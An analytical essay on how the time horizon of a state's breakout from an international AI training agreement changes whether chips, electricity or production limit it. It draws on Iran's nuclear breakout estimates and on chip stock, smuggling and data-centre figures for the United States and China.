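# How the Breakout Horizon Changes Which AI Input Limits a State

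## What is a breakout horizon, and when does an input bind?

Researchers have drafted several international agreements under which states would stop training AI systems above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and track the specialised chips that such runs require. Negotiators of such an agreement have to ask how much frontier AI (AI at or beyond the most capable systems of the day) the other side could build if it left or cheated, and by when.

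A "breakout" is a state's push, open or secret, past the limits of an agreement. The breakout horizon is the time an analyst allows for that push when measuring what the state could achieve, and its length changes the answer a good deal. In six months, a state can do little more than switch on the chips it already owns, but in ten years it can build chip plants and power stations and train a new cohort of researchers.

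### Breakout in the nuclear case

The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it refers more narrowly to the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. For uranium, the usual yardstick is 25 kilograms of highly enriched metal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed.

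Olli Heinonen, a former chief of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calculated breakout time from enrichment capacity in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges performs at most about one unit a year. So 5,000 machines need a year, and the 9,000 Iran was running in early 2015 needed six to seven months.

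The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers follows this arithmetic closely. It let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Under those limits, Iran would have needed more than a year to produce enough material for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records.

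The input that limited Iran depended on the time horizon. Over weeks, its stock of enriched uranium mattered most, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching 90%. Heinonen estimated that 18,000 centrifuges would take about three months to produce a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but four to six weeks if Iran fed them its stock of 3.5% uranium. With a six-week horizon, then, those centrifuges are enough only if Iran has that stock. Over a year, the number of running centrifuges matters most, since about 5,000 can produce a bomb's worth from natural uranium in that time.

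Over several years, the ability to install more and better centrifuges matters most. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* reports that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the following year. Critics of the deal objected that it would leave some 14,000 spare machines in storage. The Brookings piece replies that Iran had never installed that many, even in two years of rapid expansion, and that inspectors would notice if it tried. Heinonen estimated that more advanced centrifuges, perhaps ten to twenty times as efficient, would have needed at least three years to reach semi-industrial scale. The deal therefore also restricted how many advanced centrifuges Iran could make and test, as CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* stresses.

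Skill was harder to take away than machines. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year, and by May 2025 American military intelligence estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week". State Department officials thought that even a full return to the old limits would no longer restore the one-year margin, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

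Two weaknesses of the nuclear measure carry over to AI. It covers the time needed to produce the material for a bomb but not to build the bomb itself, which US intelligence estimated in 2015 would take about a year of further work, some of it in parallel with producing the material. It also assumes that the state uses facilities that inspectors know about, although the US government long thought a secret site more likely. Estimates also depend on an accurate inventory, which inspectors no longer have for Iran. Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know the exact location of a further plant at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

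### Stock, flow and lead time

The nuclear calculation fixes an amount, one bomb's worth, and solves for the time. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 25 kilograms. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability. Some writers still propose target breakout times for AI, but it is easier to fix the time and ask how much a state could have by then. Six months, two years, five years and ten years are useful horizons because a state can add different inputs within each.

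The main inputs are chips, the plants that make them (fabs), electricity and trained researchers. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are hard to count from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. They add that states can observe the broad shape of one another's investments in computing and power without any cooperation.

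Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on published specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI's sales estimates are also uncertain by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction, so a small gap between two states may not be real.

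For each input, three quantities matter. The stock is what the state has on the day the breakout starts. The flow is what it adds per year. The lead time is the delay between deciding to add something and being able to use it. If $S$ is the stock, $F$ the yearly flow and $L$ the lead time in years, the amount available at horizon $h$ is

$$x(h) = S + F \times (h - L),$$

with the second term set to zero until $h$ exceeds $L$.

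Lead times vary widely. Chips from a production line that is already running have almost no lead time beyond delivery and installation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site. New chip manufacturing capacity takes years, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). If a state runs old fabs and is also building new ones, each group needs its own flow term, and the term for the new fabs is zero at short horizons.

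The formula simplifies by holding the flow constant, although chip output has been growing fast, and by ignoring chips that wear out. It also counts the chips a state has at the end of the horizon, not the work they have done by then. A chip that arrives a week before the end has run for only a week, so new production takes longer to outweigh the installed chips than the formula suggests.

The stock also depends on when the breakout begins. If an agreement halts training but lets states keep buying chips, the stock grows while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind a paused leader and then advances in secret. The rival needs 12 months to catch up if it begins on the first day of the pause, but 5.74 months if it begins two years later, because its computing capacity has grown while the capability gap has stayed the same. The numbers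 are illustrative (Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months), but a later start shortens the catch-up time as long as capacity keeps growing.

### What it means for an input to bind

An input binds at a given horizon if a small increase in it, with all else unchanged, would raise what the state can do by that horizon more than a small increase in any other input would. Inputs with different units, such as chips and megawatts, can be compared by increasing each by one percent.

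In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied an old economic idea, the binding constraint, to decide which reforms a poor country should attempt first. In their model, each obstacle to growth has a multiplier, which is the gain from easing that obstacle slightly. The multiplier is zero when the obstacle does not bind. They warn against automatically attacking the largest distortion first. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it lacks worthwhile investments rather than savings. Similarly, the AI input that is most expensive or slowest to build may not be the one that limits a breakout.

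Suppose a state has 1.0 million H100-equivalents on the day it breaks out and receives another 0.5 million a year, starting immediately. Its electricity supply can run 1.5 million, and no new supply arrives before year three. (An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so this is a supply of about 2.1 gigawatts.) The number of working chips is the smaller of the number the state has and the number it can power.

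After six months the state has 1.25 million chips and enough electricity to run them all. Chips bind at this point, because one percent more chips would give the state 12,500 more working chips, while one percent more electricity would give it none. At one year the state has 1.5 million chips and just enough electricity to run them. At two years it has 2.0 million chips, but half a million sit idle for lack of electricity, so electricity binds and extra chips add nothing.

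This affects which inputs an agreement should control. If the other parties had removed 100,000 of this state's chips beforehand, its six-month capacity would have fallen by 8%, but its two-year capacity would not have changed.

What happens later depends on how fast the new power arrives. If the grid adds enough for 0.5 million chips a year from year three, electricity keeps binding because it grows no faster than the chip supply. A new fab that started production in year four would only add to the chips in storage. If the grid adds enough for 1.0 million a year, electricity catches up at year five and chips bind again from then on. The binding input can therefore change more than once.

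The example treats chips and electricity as useless without each other, which is nearly right, though a state short of power can still run its most efficient chips and leave the old ones off. Other inputs can replace one another to a larger extent. A shortage of chips hurts less if good researchers can learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies to AI research:

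$$Y = [\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is computing power, $L$ (in this formula only) is research labour, $\alpha$ is the weight on computing power, and $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, is a more familiar measure of the same thing. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can always make up for missing chips, though each further missing chip takes more labour to replace. If it is below one, they are complements, and a fixed set of chips limits output no matter how much labour is added. For example, with equal weights, equal starting amounts and an elasticity of one half, unlimited research labour could at most double output.

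Nobody knows whether the elasticity of substitution in AI research is above or below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used raw computing power, they got 2.58, which suggests the inputs are good substitutes. Experiments need more computing power as models grow, so they also used the number of near-frontier experiments each firm could run. That gave −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and suggests the inputs are almost perfect complements. Both estimates are weak evidence because they rest on 27 observations and on the assumption that every firm's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year.

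"Chips" may also be too broad a category. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, training and running finished models as separate possible bottlenecks, and a state could be short of one while it has enough of another, at least until it moves chips between them. Binding is therefore a matter of degree. The binding input switches cleanly at year one in the example, but in practice one input would gradually come to matter more than another, and for a while a little more of either would help.

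### Open and cut-off supply

A state's flow of chips also depends on whether other countries keep selling to it. Under open supply, it can still import chips and chipmaking tools after the breakout begins. Under cut-off supply, the flow falls to what its own fabs can make with their existing equipment. Even open supply has limits; CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole industry in 2026.

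A breakout could itself trigger the embargo. Scher and colleagues' draft includes sanctions and export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Such controls can work because there are so few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one company in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips. Finke is less hopeful about enforcement in general. He assumes that great powers would suffer little materially for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Both views can be right about different states, because an embargo is a serious threat to a country that imports most of its chips but a weaker one if the country hosts part of the supply chain or buys so much that sellers hesitate to cut it off.

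Suppose the invented state imports 0.4 million of its 0.5 million new chips a year, and an embargo stops the imports on the first day. The table gives the result in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming that from year three the state adds enough power each year for another 0.5 million chips.

| Horizon | Chips, open supply | Chips, cut-off supply | Chips the power can run | Binding input, open supply | Binding input, cut-off supply |
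|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.5 | Chips | Chips |
| Two years | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Electricity | Chips |
| Five years | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Electricity | Chips |
| Ten years | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Electricity | Chips |

The embargo reduces the state's working chips by 16% at six months and 60% at ten years, and it makes chips the limiting input throughout.

A real embargo would start later than the first day, because other states must detect the breakout and agree on a response. In the Iranian case, Heinonen allowed about two weeks for inspectors to notice an open violation, but at least three months to confirm a concealed one from environmental samples. Three months of undetected imports would bring the invented state 100,000 chips, half of what an embargo from the first day would deny it over a six-month breakout.

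## How soon does new chip production outweigh the chips already installed?

The invented state begins its breakout with 1.0 million chips and receives another 0.5 million a year. The new chips hardly matter for the first few months, but after ten years they outnumber the original million by five to one. The crossover is the horizon at which new chips contribute as much as the chips installed at the start. If chips limit the breakout, the binding input changes at the crossover from the initial stock of chips to the rate of production.

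### Constant output

If a state starts with $S$ chips and adds $F$ a year, it has $Fh$ new ones at horizon $h$. New chips equal old ones in number when $Fh = S$, which happens at

$$h = S/F.$$

For the invented state that is two years.

Training also depends on how long the chips run. One chip running for a month does one chip-month of work (the formulas here use years, which changes nothing). The old chips run for the whole breakout, so they do $S \times h$. A new chip that arrives halfway through runs for half the time, and if deliveries are even, that is also the average for all new chips. Together they do $Fh \times h/2$. Setting the two amounts equal gives

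$$h = 2S/F,$$

or four years for the invented state.

A state might instead wait and do a single training run of length $r$ that finishes at the horizon. It would have $F(h - r/2)$ new chips on average during that run, so the crossover comes at $S/F + r/2$. For a six-month run in the invented state, that is two years and three months. If the run took up the whole breakout, the crossover would again be $2S/F$. Chip-months are the better guide for a state that keeps its chips busy throughout, running experiments and training one model after another, while the plain count better indicates the largest system it could train or run at the end.

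### Growing output

World chip output has been growing fast, which brings the crossover forward. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

If the whole stock grows exponentially at rate $g$, the state has $S(e^{gh} - 1)$ new chips at horizon $h$. They equal the old ones when the stock has doubled, so the first crossover is simply one doubling time. For the second, the chips do $S(e^{gh} - 1)/g$ of work in total, and the old ones do $Sh$ of it. New and old contribute equally when the total is twice the old chips' part. Writing $x$ for $gh$, this means

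$$e^x - 1 = 2x,$$

which has the solution $x \approx 1.256$. One doubling corresponds to $x = 0.693$, so the second crossover comes after about 1.8 doubling times. With a nine-month doubling, the two crossovers fall at nine months and roughly 16 months.

This assumes that the stock grows as fast as quarterly sales, which is true only if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time. But sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and more slowly afterward. The stock was still small compared with sales when growth slowed, so it has grown faster than sales since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world stock tripled in 2025 while yearly additions grew 2.7-fold. A stock that triples each year doubles every 7.6 months, and its second crossover comes at about 14 months.

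A larger uncertainty is whether the growth will last. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering sales since 2022, put growth at 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. Money could also limit growth. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that.

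If sales had doubled every nine months for a long time and then stopped growing on the first day of a breakout, the stock would equal about 13 months of output, and the crossovers would come at 13 and 26 months. Each year of flat output before the breakout would add a year to the first crossover and two years to the second, as long as old chips kept working. The world's crossover comes early because the industry is young, and it would come later if the industry matured.

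The timing also depends on which capacity one measures. H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, but running AI agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips too, and these have improved more in newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, the crossovers come at about five and ten months. New chips therefore overtake old ones sooner if a state mainly wants to run many agents than if it mainly wants to train models.

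### The world and China

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by 1 January 2026. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older figure of 15 million, which leaves out most of the last quarter of 2025.) Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million, so if a breakout started on 1 January, Nvidia alone would match the existing stock in a little over ten months.

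Other designers add substantially to Nvidia's output. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and if that share held, world output in 2026 would be about 35 million chips. New chips would then equal old ones in number after seven months and in chip-months after 14. Both estimates are slightly too early because the calculation spreads the year's output evenly, when more of it comes towards the end. The growth formula's estimates of nine and 16 months are probably more accurate.

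No state owns all the world's chips, but the result also applies to any state that can keep buying them. If a state holds a tenth of the installed chips and gets a tenth of the new ones, the tenth cancels out of $S/F$, so its crossover comes at the same time as the world's.

China's situation is very different if its chip supply is cut off. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a stock of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production to get 1.8 million inside China, though it takes some of its inputs from Epoch AI. It counts about 1 million more that Chinese firms rent abroad and could lose in an embargo.

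Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new chips match those already installed in number after 2.3 years and in cumulative chip-months after 4.5 years.

The Chinese figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the stock between about 1.5 and 2.8 million and the second crossover between 3.4 and 6.4 years. Chinese firms other than Huawei also made a little over a fifth of China's domestically produced computing power, by ChinaTalk's count. If they kept that share in 2026, the second crossover would come at about 3.5 years.

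However, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. The remaining million or so chips are each about half as powerful as an H100, which makes them equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. At that yearly rate, China would need four years to match its installed chips in number and eight to match them in chip-months.

Moving the start to January 2027 hardly changes the result for the world, because stock and output have grown together, but it does change the result for China. Huawei's 2026 output alone would lift China's stock to about 2.9 million, while Epoch AI expects output based on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory to reach only about 1 million a year by 2028. If output stayed at 1 million a year, the crossovers would come after 2.9 and 5.8 years.

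Faster growth later in the decade would shorten the wait for the second crossover. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers expand so much that Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Huawei's output stayed at 1 million a year until the end of 2029 and then jumped to 12 million, the second crossover would come after 3.8 years instead of 5.8. However, an embargo on chipmaking tools would make the required memory expansion harder.

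The formulas also imply that new chips contribute a share $h/(h + 2S/F)$ of all chip-months by horizon $h$. The table shows this share for the two breakouts starting in January 2026, assuming output stays at its 2026 level.

| Horizon | World: 20 million installed, 35 million a year | China, cut-off supply: 2 million installed, 0.88 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 30% | 10% |
| Two years | 64% | 31% |
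| Five years | 81% | 52% |
| Ten years | 90% | 69% |

At two years, new production supplies most of the chip-months for a state with open supply, while a cut-off China still gets more than two thirds of its chip-months from chips it had on the first day. Removing a tenth of China's installed chips beforehand would reduce its chip-months by 9% at six months and by almost 5% at five years. For a state with the world's ratio of stock to output, the reduction would shrink from 7% to 2% between the same horizons. Existing chips therefore remain the main target for controls for longer when a state's production is weaker.

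### Installation delay

AI chips typically start running weeks or months after their designer sells them. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year the time had fallen to "within weeks". The full delay can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker before the chips reach a data centre.

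A three-month delay postpones the first crossover by three months. It postpones the second by more, because the new chips also have to make up for the work the old ones do in the meantime. With a nine-month doubling, the second crossover moves from 16 months to about 21. In the Chinese case, it moves from 4.5 years to 5.0.

The stock also includes chips waiting to be installed. A state that loses its imports on the first day can still install these over the following months, so its working capacity may keep rising for a while after an embargo begins.

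### How long chips last

Failure and ageing, by contrast, bring the crossover forward because they reduce the old stock first. The size of this effect depends on a chip's useful life, which people in the industry dispute.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes a chip lifespan of three to six years. Critics quoted by SpaceDaily in December 2025 considered two or three years realistic, while Nvidia defended four to six. The often-repeated claim that AI chips last at most three years under heavy use is poorly sourced. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an unnamed Google employee.

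The better evidence for short lives comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this into a failure rate of about 9% a year, or 27% over three years. But that counts every interruption as a lost chip, and some chips may have returned to use after a restart or repair. Even a 9% annual loss would only bring China's second crossover forward from 4.5 years to about 4.3.

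Older machines suggest that chips can last longer. Goedecke points to a study of the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the graphics chips survived three years. At six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google says it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. Companies have reasons to claim that their chips last, and newer chips draw more power than Titan's did. This evidence therefore doesn't settle how long an H100 lasts, but it does make three years look too low as a physical limit.

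Data centres retire many chips for economic reasons well before they break. Each generation does more computing per watt, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre short of power may earn more by replacing working chips with newer ones. A state in a breakout would make the same choice only if it had enough new chips to use up its electricity. If China were cut off, with few new chips and power to spare, it would keep its old chips running until they failed.

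Repairs would be harder under an embargo, though. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on an American supercomputer with A100s and H100s, and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. A state that cannot buy spares would have to take them from its working stock.

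If every chip lasts $\ell$ years and the installed chips are of evenly mixed ages, the second crossover becomes

$$h = \frac{2}{F/S + 1/\ell}.$$

If chips last six years, the time China's new production takes to outweigh its installed chips falls from 4.5 years to 3.3, and if they last three years, it falls to 2.6. The world's time falls only from 14 months to about 12, even with a three-year life. Epoch AI can therefore reasonably leave retirements out of its count of the world's chips, but leaving them out would be a mistake for a state whose output is small compared with its stock. The effect in China would probably arrive later than the formula implies, since most of its Huawei and smuggled chips were less than two years old at the end of 2025.

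Over ten years, chip lifetime matters more than the initial stock. Once the original chips have worn out, a state with constant output can have at most its annual output multiplied by the chip lifetime in years. At 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would level off at 2.6 million if chips last three years and 5.3 million if they last six. If none wore out, it would have 10.8 million after a decade.

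The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for sales of chips but not of chipmaking equipment, for a similar reason. They expect chip sales to affect a country's AI capacity for only a few years, because chips last only that long. A country with its own chip industry, however, could leave the agreement and keep producing chips. The distinction is sound at long horizons. But if chips last six years or more, a country with little production of its own could stockpile imports while it complied and still be using many of them five years into a breakout.

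## What limits a breakout that must succeed within months?

A state with a six-month horizon has no time to build chip plants or power stations or to train researchers, so it has to work with roughly the chips, electricity and staff it has on the first day. It can still change how it uses them and install chips that already exist.

In a six-month breakout at the world's 2026 rates, chips sold after the first day would supply 30% of all chip-months if every chip started work on the day of sale. If installation takes three months, they would supply only 10%. In that case, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at the start of 2026, and 4 million were waiting to be installed. Over the next six months, the running chips would supply 76% of chip-months and the waiting chips 14%. For a cut-off China, new chips would supply about 3%.

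New chips can still add a lot of compute if supply stays open. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly what all of China had at the start of that year.

### How many chips the United States and China have

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's own production to work out national shares. According to the October 2026 estimate in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because many of its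 chips are weaker models.

These shares give the United States about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the start of 2026, and China about 2 million. The gap has since widened. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. If that share holds all year, the country will end 2026 with roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, against about 3 million in China.

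The American share is similar in other counts, but the Chinese share varies more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, but only among the supercomputers in its dataset. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Most of the difference between 5% and 10% comes from what each method includes. The ownership figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally, which come to a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. It leaves out an estimated 660,000 smuggled chips and, by ChinaTalk's count, about 200,000 from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. Including both groups raises the figure to about 1.9 million, or a little over 9% of the world total.

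The reconciliation assumes that the customs method detects most smuggled chips, which is plausible but unproven. China sometimes records arrivals that the exporting country does not record as exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

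Smuggling is the largest uncertainty about the chips inside China. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled (90% range), and it used two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave 700,000.

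The two results are close, but both are uncertain. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI put that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on evidence about tax evasion. The second relies on journalists' interviews with a small number of sellers. For a six-month breakout, this uncertainty matters more than how many chips Chinese factories can make. The range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million wide, about three times what Huawei makes in half a year.

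Chinese firms also rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (ChinaTalk's range is 600,000 to 1.8 million), and a forecast reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) has this reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms could use these chips for large training runs, because of communication delays over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since the delay matters little if all the chips in a run are in the same foreign data centre. But the owner or the host country could switch rented chips off, so they are useful in a secret breakout only until someone discovers it, and of doubtful use in an open one.

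### What a state can change in six months

The quickest way to get more computing power for training is to take it from other uses. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and advertisements, and did scientific work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The United States had about 12 million running, so if the government gave them all to one project, that project would have about seven times as many as OpenAI.

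This complicates the claim that installed chips dominate at six months. If a state has $S$ chips and devotes a fraction $a$ of them to the breakout, the work they do by horizon $h$ is

$$C = a \times S \times h.$$

Raising the share of chips used for frontier development, $a$, by one percent helps exactly as much as raising the stock of installed chips, $S$, by one percent. A state that raises this share from one fifth to three fifths triples its effort without adding any chips. The installed stock alone becomes the limit only after the state has redirected as many chips as it can.

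Law and politics mostly determine how many chips a state can redirect to a breakout. Cloud companies have contracts with their customers, and businesses would notice if their AI services stopped. A secret breakout would have to redirect fewer chips, because a sudden shortage of rentable ones would alert other states. China has one technical advantage because it bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth. These suit serving users better than training, so China could keep its services running on them and move its stronger chips to the breakout.

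A state can also import chips that are already made. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the stockpile equals about a fifth of the H100-equivalents China will have at the end of 2026.

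Suppose China broke out in January 2027 and installed all 600,000 stored chips at an even pace over the first three months. They would add 16% to the work its existing chips could do by the end of June. Huawei's new production would add 2%, assuming it made 1 million H100-equivalents a year and installation took three months. Inspectors concerned about a short breakout would therefore learn more by checking warehouses for stored chips than by checking factories.

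The stored chips need data centres to run in, and 600,000 H200s would draw roughly 0.8 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Finished buildings can take new chips quickly. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, a building passed its completion checks in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months to install the servers. The building should add 23,000 H100-equivalents to a site that had 81,000. Epoch AI also assumes, from reports on the surrounding development zone, that only about 76% of the racks at Horinger are in use. If so, chips are scarcer than space there, and Huawei could add nearly a third more chips without constructing anything.

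However, not every finished building is suitable for AI chips. Horinger's northern zone has nearly identical buildings, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found far fewer cooling towers there in satellite images. They concluded that the zone probably does not house powerful AI chips, which give off much more heat than ordinary servers.

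New buildings help much less. Even if a state matched the four-month record that Finke cites, a data centre started on the first day would be ready for only the last third of a six-month breakout. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months, which is too long. Ordinary projects are slower. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar one at Huawei's site in Wuhu. If an agreement limited only chips or training, a state could put up empty buildings while still complying, and so start the breakout with the slow construction already done.

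### The largest sites

The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put a large run in one place. A state's chips may be hundreds of kilometres apart, so the size of its largest site matters as well as its total stock.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity by measuring the cooling equipment on its roofs in satellite images, working out how much power the buildings could use, and estimating from Huawei's sales which chips were available to fill them. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

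A few Chinese sites may be somewhat larger than Horinger. Cottier and Bye name two that are likely to match or slightly exceed it, and another Epoch AI dataset lists Alibaba's site at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026. That is still only 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. In the same dataset, the size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is therefore about as large today as the world's largest site was two years ago.

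Linking sites could change this comparison more than any construction project. At the start of 2026, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, nearly twice the present size of Colossus 2. It would not need a site that large if it could use all of them for a single run, but if it could use only one site, it would have about a tenth of the computing power the United States can put at a single site.

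The usual approach is to let each site train separately and merge the results at intervals, which reduces the traffic between sites. China has a 40-city network for this kind of training, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure deserves caution until someone demonstrates it on a frontier-scale training run. China's chips are also a mixture of Huawei models, older legal Nvidia chips and newer smuggled ones. Chips of different speeds are hard to use in the same run because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.

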